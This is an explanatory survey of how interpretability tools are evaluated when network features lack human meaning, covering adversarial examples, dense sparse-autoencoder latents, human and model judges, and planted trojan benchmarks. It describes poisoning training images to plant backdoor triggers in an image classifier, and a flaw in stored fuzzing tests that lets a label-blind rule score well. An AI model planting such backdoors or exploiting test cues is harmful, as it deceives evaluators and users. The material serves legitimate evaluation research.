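# Evaluating interpretability tools when network features lack human-interpretable meaning

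## What it means for a network's features to lack human meaning

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to find out what a trained neural network responds to and how it arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input (a photograph, a passage of text) into an output (a label, a guess at the next word) through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts gradually until the outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. Engineers don't specify what the network should look for. When the network runs, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, and these lists must contain whatever the network picks up about the input.

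A feature is a pattern in the input, or in the activations, that the network detects and uses. It is human-interpretable when people can recognize it and describe it in words. Interpretability is a matter of degree and depends on the person. A radiologist, for example, can name shadows on a scan that look like nothing to anyone else. An interpretability tool is a method for describing what a trained network responds to or how it computes. Its output might be a heat map of influential pixels or a list of the sentences that activate a given unit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers used to inspect units one at a time and report what they found. Early layers of image networks detected edges, and some neurons in text networks tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

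Many neurons can respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Researchers try to separate these mixtures with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units, called latents, out of many thousands. They hope that each latent has a single meaning.

Researchers compare interpretability tools using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark usually needs ground truth, a correct answer that the evaluator knows in advance. Nobody has that answer for an ordinary network, since the tools are meant to find it. Evaluators can get around this by planting a known behavior in the network, called a trojan or backdoor. For example, they can train a network to output "bus" for any photograph containing a small yellow sticker, then check whether a tool reveals that the sticker triggers this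 output.

### Four different cases

Stickers and brackets are easy to recognize. People call a network's features meaningless in at least four situations where they can't recognize them, and the reasons for this differ.

Some patterns that affect a network's output are imperceptible to people. Shifting every pixel in a photograph of a dog by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, in directions computed from the network's weights, can make the network output "airplane" even though a person still sees the same dog. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. When amplified enough to be visible, the perturbation looks like colored static.

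Other features are internal units that people can inspect but not label. For example, a reader may see that a latent is active on a third of the words in a text but find nothing that those words share.

A feature may also lack human meaning because it represents knowledge that people do not have yet, as with the chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters. Other features are intermediate quantities that people can specify exactly but still find unfamiliar. For example, a network that finds the second-largest number in a list may compute a weighted mixture of the entries that matches no step a person would take. This difficulty arises even in the tiny networks of the AlgZoo collection, where a person can read every weight.

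Teaching may solve the problem in the chess case, but it will not help with the dog photograph. The evidence for the photograph case is also the oldest and most contested.

### The relabeling experiment

Before 2019, researchers mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or statistical accidents in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the perturbations exploit real regularities in the data that people can't perceive.

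Their definitions cover the simple case of two classes, with labels $y = +1$ or $-1$. A feature is a function $f$ that assigns a number to each input $x$, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives when an adversary picks the worst small change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

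$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but a tiny perturbation can make the feature indicate the wrong class. Standard training rewards the network only for classifying ordinary images correctly, so it doesn't discourage the network from relying on such features.

To find out whether these features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following procedure:

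1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane.
2. For each training image $x$, choose a target class $t$. Search among the images within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ for the one that the classifier most strongly assigns to $t$, that is, the one with the lowest loss $L(x', t)$.
3. Discard the true label and attach $t$ to the perturbed image.
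4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test it on the original test photographs, unperturbed and correctly labeled.

They chose the target class either at random for each image or by a fixed rule that gave every image of one class the same wrong label. They repeated the procedure on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. The accuracies on clean test images were as follows.

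| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, the new training sets look mislabeled because a picture of a cat, for example, is labeled "dog". Under random relabeling, the visible content barely helps predict the label. Under the fixed rule, every visible cat is labeled "dog", so a network that learned only from what people can see would label clean cats as dogs and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. The perturbations toward "dog" must therefore contain something that real photographs of dogs also contain.

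An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes, whether or not anyone finds it understandable. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that if a network relies on patterns people cannot read, an explanation made only of readable parts is not fully faithful, because it leaves out some of what produced the output. Tools that smooth or filter their output until it looks sensible may hide predictive features, and a person who judges tools by eye will prefer them because their output looks sensible.

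### Objections and later evidence

The experiment replicates, and the arguments have been over how to interpret its results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially skeptical researchers reimplemented it and got the effect. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed labels on CIFAR-10.

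A perturbation toward "dog" might leak a faint trace of ordinary, visible dog features into an image, and a new network could learn from that trace. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this contributes a little to the random-label result and found no evidence of it in the fixed-label one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, say they designed the fixed-label set largely for this reason, since any leaked trace there has to compete with a whole visible cat. The fixed-label accuracy is therefore the better evidence, even though it is the lower of the two.

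Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, disputed the inference itself. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, kept the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set. Wallace explains this as distillation, since the wrong labels come from a trained network and so carry information about it into the new one. Engstrom and colleagues answer that this information is exactly the set of features the first network used, as they had already claimed. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it labels a horse in a meadow "frog", and the next network learns the association too. That reply seems right, but people can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence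 of unreadable features. The case for those depends on the perturbations being too small to see.

Not every adversarial perturbation is a feature. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a search for perturbations that fool one network but not a group of similarly trained networks. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with them, clean accuracy fell to 2.5%. With ordinary perturbations, clean accuracy was 23.7%, and the network more often assigned the shifted label, which is based on the visible content (40.4%). When the limit was on the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the order reversed, with clean accuracy at 33.2% and the shifted label at 27.3%. How much a network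 relies on the invisible pattern rather than the visible one evidently depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbation.

Crawford and colleagues devise a way to measure Nakkiran's contrast. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, average their outputs, and compute how far the average moves between the original image and the perturbed one. They divide this by the typical distance between clean images from the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also treat the image as having changed class, which indicates a feature of the data. A score near 0 indicates a flaw specific to the attacked network's weights. With changes of at most 3/255 per pixel, 39.6% of successful attacks on a standard network scored below 0.10; at 8/255, only 0.2% did. An evaluator who finds a pattern they can't interpret therefore can't assume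 that it is a feature of the data, though testing it on a few retrained copies of the network will help determine whether it is.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival account that bears more directly on human meaning. Gorton and Lewis start from the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions in activation space overlap. Activating feature $i$ by an amount $\delta_i$ then also changes a target feature by $\delta_i \epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is the overlap between the two directions. Each change is negligible, but an attacker can combine many of them to make the sum $\sum_i \delta_i \epsilon_i$ large. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image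 network, strong attacks raised the number of active SAE latents in the last stage from about 126 to about 351.

If this is correct, a perturbation looks like static because it pushes hundreds of unrelated features at once, even though each feature might be interpretable on its own. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabeling result as learning from interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they did not rerun the experiment to test this. They also cannot directly change the overlap in a real network, so how much it contributes there is unknown.

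Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure the mismatch between people and networks in another way. They search for images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence and estimate the number of independent directions in which those images vary. For photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, the estimates are about 10 to 20. For the images that a standard network accepts as that class, one estimate is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Part of the gap comes from the method, which starts each search from random noise and stops as soon as confidence is high enough, so much of the noise remains. Even so, the result means that practically any noise image is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose accepted images varied in fewer directions resisted attacks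 better.

Giving up unreadable features can also reduce accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained on the relabeled images scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. They did not run the fixed-label version, so some leakage is possible. When they trained networks to resist perturbations, and so to rely mainly on robust features, accuracy on the tissue slides fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The resistant network did better on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted slides, scoring 45.8% compared with 24.9% for the ordinary one. A hospital with stable equipment therefore has a reason to keep features that its doctors cannot read.

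Cleaning the training data does not reliably remove non-robust features either. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the non-robust features came back. Their network got 42.2% of images right under attacks of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for a network trained directly against attacks.

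The word "imperceptible" needs some care, because people can sometimes pick the machine's label for an image out of a list even if they would never suggest it themselves. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people had to guess what label a computer would give to adversarial images. It reports that they chose correctly well above chance for most of the images tested.

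### Dense latents in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model takes a vector of activations $\mathbf{x}$, computes latents $\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$, and reconstructs the activations as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and forces most latents to be zero on any given token (a word or piece of a word). Yet some latents are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. These latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and researchers suspected they were artifacts of training.

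In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested that suspicion on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They erased the directions spanned by dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE had hardly any dense latents, though it should have had them if they were a by-product of SAE training. When the researchers instead erased the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as usual, so the density comes from the language model's activations. Many dense latents also come in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, which suggests that each pair represents the two ends of one scale.

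Several groups have recognizable functions. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a certain letter. For one latent, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R.

Every attempt to label the most instructive group of latents failed. These latents line up with directions that the model's output step maps nearly to zero, and the tokens they promote are mostly gibberish. Sun and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, or how evenly probability is spread over the possible next tokens. Some removals changed the entropy far more than removing randomly chosen latents did. The effect shrank when they froze the step that rescales activations before the output. This suggests that activity in one of these directions makes the whole vector longer,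 so the rescaling shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less confident. A reader could not have reached that description from a list of example sentences. Other latents in the group had negligible effects on entropy, and what they do is still a guess.

Another group of latents has meanings that change with the text. One pair appeared to separate casino facts from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along such a pair, a language model judge could usually match the new text to one side if it had examples from the same passage. With examples from other passages, it answered "unclear" in 53% to 80% of cases. The latents may be placeholders for the current topic, but the researchers could not rule out that the latents represent some general property nobody has managed to name.

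### Whether the lack of meaning lasts

In a 2023 episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, host Daniel Filan asked Stephen Casper how strongly the relabeling experiment counts against relying on human intuition. Casper, an MIT doctoral student working on interpretability and adversarial attacks, had cited the experiment as a warning that people might be unable to pick up everything useful that networks can. Filan replied that a mathematical pattern can look random until someone finds a theorem that explains it, and every step of the proof may make sense. He suggested that strange behavior in a network might likewise have an explanation built from intuitive facts.

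Casper agreed that this was possible and said that it greatly changes the task. He had meant a human-centric approach to be one where a person looks at something and easily says in words what it is, which does not work for typical perturbations. Filan's proposal needs new basic terms of description. Casper suggested that specific perturbations could serve as these terms, even if each one looks like "glitter in an image" on its own. He expected this to take a lot of automation.

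The reason for that expectation emerges later in the conversation, when Casper splits the work of explaining a network's internals into forming a hypothesis and testing it. He considers testing tractable, but compares forming hypotheses to getting a computer to write programs from a specification or from examples, which has been a hard problem for decades. Filan is less pessimistic because a researcher with the weights already knows exactly what the network computes and only has to translate it. Either way, someone or something still has to find the theorem in the analogy.

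The entropy latents fit this exchange fairly well, though the work on them came two years later. They looked like noise to anyone reading the text that activated them. They made sense once researchers described them using different primitives (ignored output directions and a rescaling step) and an intervention confirmed the description. So they were meaningless to people only temporarily, and only when judged by the activating text. The same may be true of other features, including some patterns in adversarial perturbations if Gorton and Lewis are right about how those arise. No explanation will make the dog photograph look like an airplane, but people can reason competently about such patterns without seeing them, as they do with many other things.

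Some features may have no short explanation, and Filan did not claim that every feature has one. But when an evaluator records a feature as uninterpretable, it means that particular people could not interpret it using the terms they had at the time. An evaluator who then discards the feature, or marks down the tool that found it, mistakes a fact about those people for a property of the network.

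## Human-facing and machine-facing evaluation

Before choosing a test, an evaluator has to decide which person or program will use the tool's output, since the score should measure how useful the output is to that user. A hospital that expects radiologists to catch a classifier's errors needs to know whether the output helps them do so. A security team that wants to block poisoned images may only need a pattern that a program can match, whether it looks like a sticker or like static.

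### Who the score is about

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged interpretability by a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use the tool do their real job with it. Doctors might diagnose patients using the tool's explanations, and the researcher would compare their results with those of doctors who had explanations written by people. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that almost anyone can do it. For example, a participant sees an explanation and an input and tries to predict the network's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes some property of the explanation, such as how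 few terms it contains, and uses that as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mostly when earlier experiments have shown that the property helps people.

Functionally-grounded evaluation depends on human understanding, although it seems to suit features that people can't read, since it requires no human readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human understands, and their proxies stand for that ability. Counting the terms in an explanation, for example, is worthwhile only because people follow short explanations more easily. If an experiment showed that short explanations confused people, the count would no longer measure quality.

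An evaluation is human-facing if it scores a tool by what people can understand or do with the output. It is machine-facing if the score comes from a computed test, or from another program's use of the output, and no person has to understand the feature. A stand-in evaluation, which uses a model to imitate the judgment a person would give, is still human-facing even though no people take part, because that judgment is what it tries to measure.

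Stand-ins for human judges and machine-facing tests can look the same because both are programs that output a number. They differ in how the evaluator would treat human disagreement with that number. The evaluator would conclude that a stand-in had made an error, but would consider the disagreement irrelevant to a machine-facing test.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, include a simple machine-facing test. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding together about 20 of them at a time. These directions mean nothing to anyone. They then trained SAEs on the activations and measured how closely each true direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ matched the nearest direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ that the SAE had learned:

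$$\text{Recovery}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \frac{\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{f}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert}$$

When all directions were equally common, one type of SAE (TopK) recovered 99.9% of them. Another type (BatchTopK) reconstructed the activations reasonably well, explaining about 67% of their variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a match above 0.8. Human judges could not have told which SAE was better, because neither produced anything readable.

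### A benchmark built around people

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a human-facing benchmark. They planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. To do this, they altered or relabeled a small share of the ImageNet training images, then trained the network for two more passes over the training set. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

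| Type of trojan (four of each) | What triggers it | Share of images poisoned | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | 1 in 3,000 | Smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in some texture | 1 in 3,000 | Piggy bank in a jellybean texture gives "ruler" | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | About 1 in 1,500 | Fork gives "cicada" | 30.8–42.8% |

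Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph, and the other half work only on photographs of one class, such as piggy banks. For the class-specific trojans, Casper and colleagues also added the trigger to images of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the network had to learn the combination of trigger and class. Casper explained in his AXRP interview with Filan that the natural-feature trojans are weaker partly because the program that searched the training set for forks and donuts made mistakes. He also considered them the most relevant to practical debugging. Networks learn similar accidental associations from ordinary data, such as between tennis balls and dogs.

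The tools on trial were feature synthesis tools, which construct an input that pushes the network toward a chosen output. There were nine:

- TABOR, a method from security research for reconstructing trojan triggers.
- Four versions of feature visualization, which adjusts an image until a chosen neuron is highly active.
- Adversarial patches, which are small images optimized to change the output wherever they appear in a photograph.
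- Two methods that produce such patches with an image generator, so that they look more like real objects.
- SNAFUE, which searches a large collection of natural images for ones that affect the network in the same way as a synthetic patch.

For each trojan, Casper and colleagues generated 100 images with each tool and kept the 10 that scored best on the tool's own objective. They recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine tools. For every trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. With 100 people answering each question, the standard error on any one result is at most 5 percentage points.

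Participants who saw the results from all the tools did best, at 49% on average, though their lead over the best single tools was not statistically significant. The best individual tools were SNAFUE, one version of feature visualization, and the two generator methods. TABOR and the two feature visualization methods that build images from wave patterns showed no convincing success. Images made for the output neuron of the target class helped people more than images made for ten internal neurons that strongly affect it. Casper and colleagues suggest that many neurons together represent a trigger, and that individual neurons also respond to many unrelated things. None of the tools generally helped people find the style triggers.

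In the same study, Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution tools, which take an existing image and score each pixel for its influence on the network's output. They ran the tools on photographs containing a trojan patch and computed the correlation between each resulting map and a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Their baseline was an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using the network. Most of the tools struggled to beat it. Five did somewhat better on average, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

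The attribution test's scoring rule makes it machine-facing. The patches happened to be recognizable, but an evaluator could compute the same correlation for a square of static, whereas a multiple-choice question about static would have no sensible options.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a public contest based on the survey. Entrants had to beat the 49% record on the 12 known trojans or name the triggers of four secret ones, all natural features. Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of one of the generator methods. Yun's team and another entrant, Nicolson, identified all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Across the original study and the contest, several tools helped people find every patch and natural-feature trojan, but not the style trojans.

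Unlike the other methods, Nicolson's TextCAVs outputs text. It converts the name of a concept into a direction in the network's activation space and measures how sensitive a class is to that direction. It then ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is than a clean one. This works very well when the trigger is a carrot, but a language model generated the list of candidate concepts, so the list could not include a trigger that has no name.

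### Where a human-facing test stops

The style trojans show why any score of this kind is hard to interpret. A participant answers correctly if the tool produces something that resembles the trigger and the participant recognizes it, so a wrong answer could mean that either step failed. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues say that current techniques may not be able to interpret stylistic triggers, or that the triggers may be too uninterpretable for crowdworkers to find. A developer trying to improve the tool would need to know which explanation applies, but a low survey score can't distinguish between them.

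A better tool or a more patient participant might solve the problem for a jellybean texture, but the second step always fails for an imperceptible trigger, so even a perfect reconstruction would score at chance. Casper and colleagues avoided this by choosing triggers that the general public would easily recognize. They say they only evaluate tools meant to help humans. For features that are not human-interpretable, they refer readers to BackdoorBench, a security benchmark for trojans, and RobustBench, which ranks networks by their resistance to adversarial attacks. They also note that security researchers worry most about the imperceptible triggers that their benchmark leaves out.

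Filan had asked about this restriction in the interview, a few months before the final version of the study. Casper replied that recognizable triggers were "kind of a matter of convenience" and not crucial to the approach. They fitted the experiments and matched other research his group was building on. He said he would welcome a benchmark with triggers people can't perceive. But a human could not check the answers with such triggers, so researchers would need an automated way to test whether a synthesized feature resembles the planted one. He expected this to be difficult.

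The restriction also affects which tools perform best. Casper said in the same conversation that the more successful synthesis tools usually succeed because of better priors, or built-in assumptions about what the answer should look like. A generator trained on photographs tends to produce things that look like photographs, which helps when the trigger is a fork but can prevent the tool from finding a trigger unlike anything in the photographs. Casper wondered whether, in that case, the generator would be much better than the dataset it learned from.

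One competition entry, Prototype Generation, deliberately used very weak priors. Its developers, Tagade and Rumbelow, accepted that stronger priors might make features easier for people to recognize, but they wanted to avoid sensible-looking images that misrepresent what the network learned. Their method found three of the four secret triggers. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues say that it may be especially good at showing uncommon features, an ability the contest did not measure, so it would be unwise to conclude from the record table that tools with strong priors are better in general.

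### Models that imitate human judges

Surveying 1,000 people is expensive, so Casper and colleagues tried replacing them with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For each question, they used CLIP to convert the tool's images and the eight answer options into vectors, then turned the similarity between each image and each option into probabilities. People did better than CLIP and were more consistent, and they recommend human trials until automated methods improve.

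That comparison is dated, since CLIP was released in 2021 and current models describe images much better. The two scores are also not quite comparable, because the human score is the share of people who chose the right option, while the CLIP score is the average probability CLIP gave that option, which can be low even when CLIP ranks it first. But even a model that imitated people perfectly would not have extended the benchmark to imperceptible triggers, because it would have reproduced people's answers, including their failures.

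Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had more success with single units in image networks. They automated an existing experiment in which a participant sees a set $E^+$ of images that strongly activate a unit and a set $E^-$ that barely activate it. The participant then gets two new images, $q^+$ and $q^-$, and has to say which one activates the unit more. In place of the participant, Zimmermann and colleagues used DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images are. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between image $q$ and the images in $E$. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

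$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\big(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big) - \big(s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human results. Averaging $p$ over 20 such tasks gives the unit's machine interpretability score.

The automated score correlates at 0.80 with human performance on individual units, close to the limit of about 0.82 that random variation in the human data would impose on even a perfect predictor. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score's predictions by picking untested units with very high and very low scores and running the experiment with 236 new participants. The participants found the high-scoring units easier and the low-scoring ones harder than random units. The score covered more than 70 million units, compared with the 767 that earlier researchers had tested with people.

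This measure imitates human judgments very well, as it was designed to. DreamSim's developers tuned it to match human ratings of similarity, and Zimmermann and colleagues describe the goal of understanding a network as "inherently human-centric". Suppose a unit responds to a faint pattern that occurs equally in pictures of dogs, boats and kitchens. To a person, $E^+$ and $E^-$ both look like random collections of pictures. If DreamSim rates them as a person would, the four similarities are about equal, the expression in brackets is near zero, and $p$ is about 0.5. The unit would score at chance even if it responded to the pattern with perfect consistency and mattered a great deal to the output.

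### Language models as labelers and scorers

Evaluations of sparse autoencoders usually use a language model in place of human judges. One model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short label for them. A model then receives the label with some new passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. This second step can use detection, where the model judges whole passages, or fuzzing, where it judges whether marked tokens fit the label.

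*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, scores the answers. It uses windows of 21 tokens. The correct answer $y_m$ for window $m$ is "active" if the latent exceeds 1% of its highest recorded value anywhere in the window. The score for latent $\ell$ is the share of $M = 14$ windows on which the model's answer $\hat{y}_m$ is correct:

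$$\text{Score}(\ell) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Researchers still use scores of this type as the measure of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, reports 0.866 for neurons in a new kind of language model and 0.565 for an ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. It justifies the measure by citing evidence that such scores agree closely with human assessments. *DECODE* (2026) mentions a risk that a model that both writes and scores labels will favor its own, though yes-or-no questions leave less room for this than asking the model to judge a label's quality.

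In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue that a latent is interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp what activates it, even if they can't put it into words. In their test, a judge sees five short passages and has to find the only one that doesn't activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also gave it to the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose scores for the latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

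Removing the label means a latent no longer needs a name. It still has to make sense to people, because Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the "gold standard" and accept model judges only if their judgments correlate strongly with it. They found that people mostly rated latents as more interpretable than Claude did. They call this good news because it suggests that language models aren't finding "convoluted patterns" in the activations that humans can't find.

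A model that stands in for human judges inherits their limits, because developers check it against human answers and keep it if it agrees. If the model detected a real regularity that people had missed, it would find the intruder where they failed, and its correlation with them would fall. It would then be a worse judge by the human gold standard, but a better one for an evaluator who only wanted to know whether the latent responds to something consistent. The same experiment can serve both purposes. It becomes machine-facing when the evaluator scores the model against the recorded activations and stops correcting it toward human opinion.

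Requiring a label also limits which latents researchers study. The entropy latents described earlier would probably score poorly on detection and fuzzing, so a researcher who filtered latents by label score would discard them before anyone ran the intervention that explained them.

A test can involve human similarity judgments even when it uses no labels. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether a latent that appears to represent watermelons is active on all text about watermelons or only some of it. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and had it write 10 similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new passages that also activated it. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity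 on average.

In a blinded check, human annotators rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from ones that had activated it, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so the quality of the passages does not explain the failures. Tian and colleagues conclude that these latents have a defect that the label score misses. This is surely right in some cases, because SAE training can make a general latent for mathematics inactive whenever a more specific one for algebra is active. But the check measured only whether people could distinguish the passages. A latent that is active on some watermelon passages and not others may be tracking a difference that neither the annotators nor the language model could detect. The test does not separate these two explanations, and an evaluator would have to examine what the latent does inside the network to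 do so.

### Good scores from random networks

Stand-in scores can also be high when there is little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. They labeled and scored 100 latents from each SAE using fuzzing.

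In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. On the largest model, the curves for trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested. The gap was larger for small models, which agrees with an earlier study that found a clear difference in a one-layer network. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's input vector for every token with fresh noise each time the token appeared. Scores for this version fell almost to chance.

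The control suggests that the good scores come from latents that respond to individual words. In a random network, a word still enters as the same vector each time, and the random layers pass on enough of that vector for an SAE to pick it out. One latent from a random network was active on the word "trainers", and others on "papers" and "Fest". Such latents are easy to label and score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract, but stayed low in random networks. Some latents in the trained networks were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, but average scores don't show this difference between trained and random networks.

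Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find something real in trained networks. They also allow that an SAE on a random network may correctly describe the simple thing the network does, which is to preserve its input. The label for the "trainers" latent is true, but it describes English text rather than anything training put into the network. A person scoring these labels by hand would presumably make the same mistake, since the label is readable and predicts the activations. The mistake is to treat readability as evidence that a tool has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend computing every such score on a randomized network as well, which takes little effort compared with a human trial.

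In the study mentioned earlier, Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on a real language model but froze some parts at random values, or kept the directions close to their random starting points. These restricted SAEs reached a label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This control is weaker than a random network because the remaining parts could still learn to compensate. Still, a difference of a few hundredths in label score between two SAEs is poor evidence that one has found better features.

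The way test items are constructed can reveal the correct answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents and their labels. The code for these tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages that did not activate the latent and 1.9 in passages that did. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and only counts the marks. When given the number of marks used for inactive passages, the rule reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. A version that was not given this number scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

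The language models do not seem to have exploited this flaw. When Chen removed the cue, the model he retested scored about the same, and he found no evidence that published rankings are wrong. Labels do carry information: on ordinary passages without the cues, another model's predicted activations had an average correlation with the true values of 0.331 when it was given the real label and 0.013 when it was given a different latent's label. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label and the score with a shuffled label does not. Evaluators could apply this test to any stand-in and to human surveys.

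### The case for each kind

The best argument for keeping people in the evaluation is that they may notice what the problem statement leaves out. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when that statement is incomplete. Postal sorting machines need no explanation because everyone knows what counts as a correct result. But the designers of a clinical system might aim to control cholesterol and forget to ask whether patients will keep to the treatment. A doctor who understands the system may notice the omission, while a computed test would catch it only if the person who wrote the test had already thought of it. Casper similarly told Filan that techniques involving human oversight have a value of their own, and that a toolbox should contain some techniques that empower people and some that work automatically.

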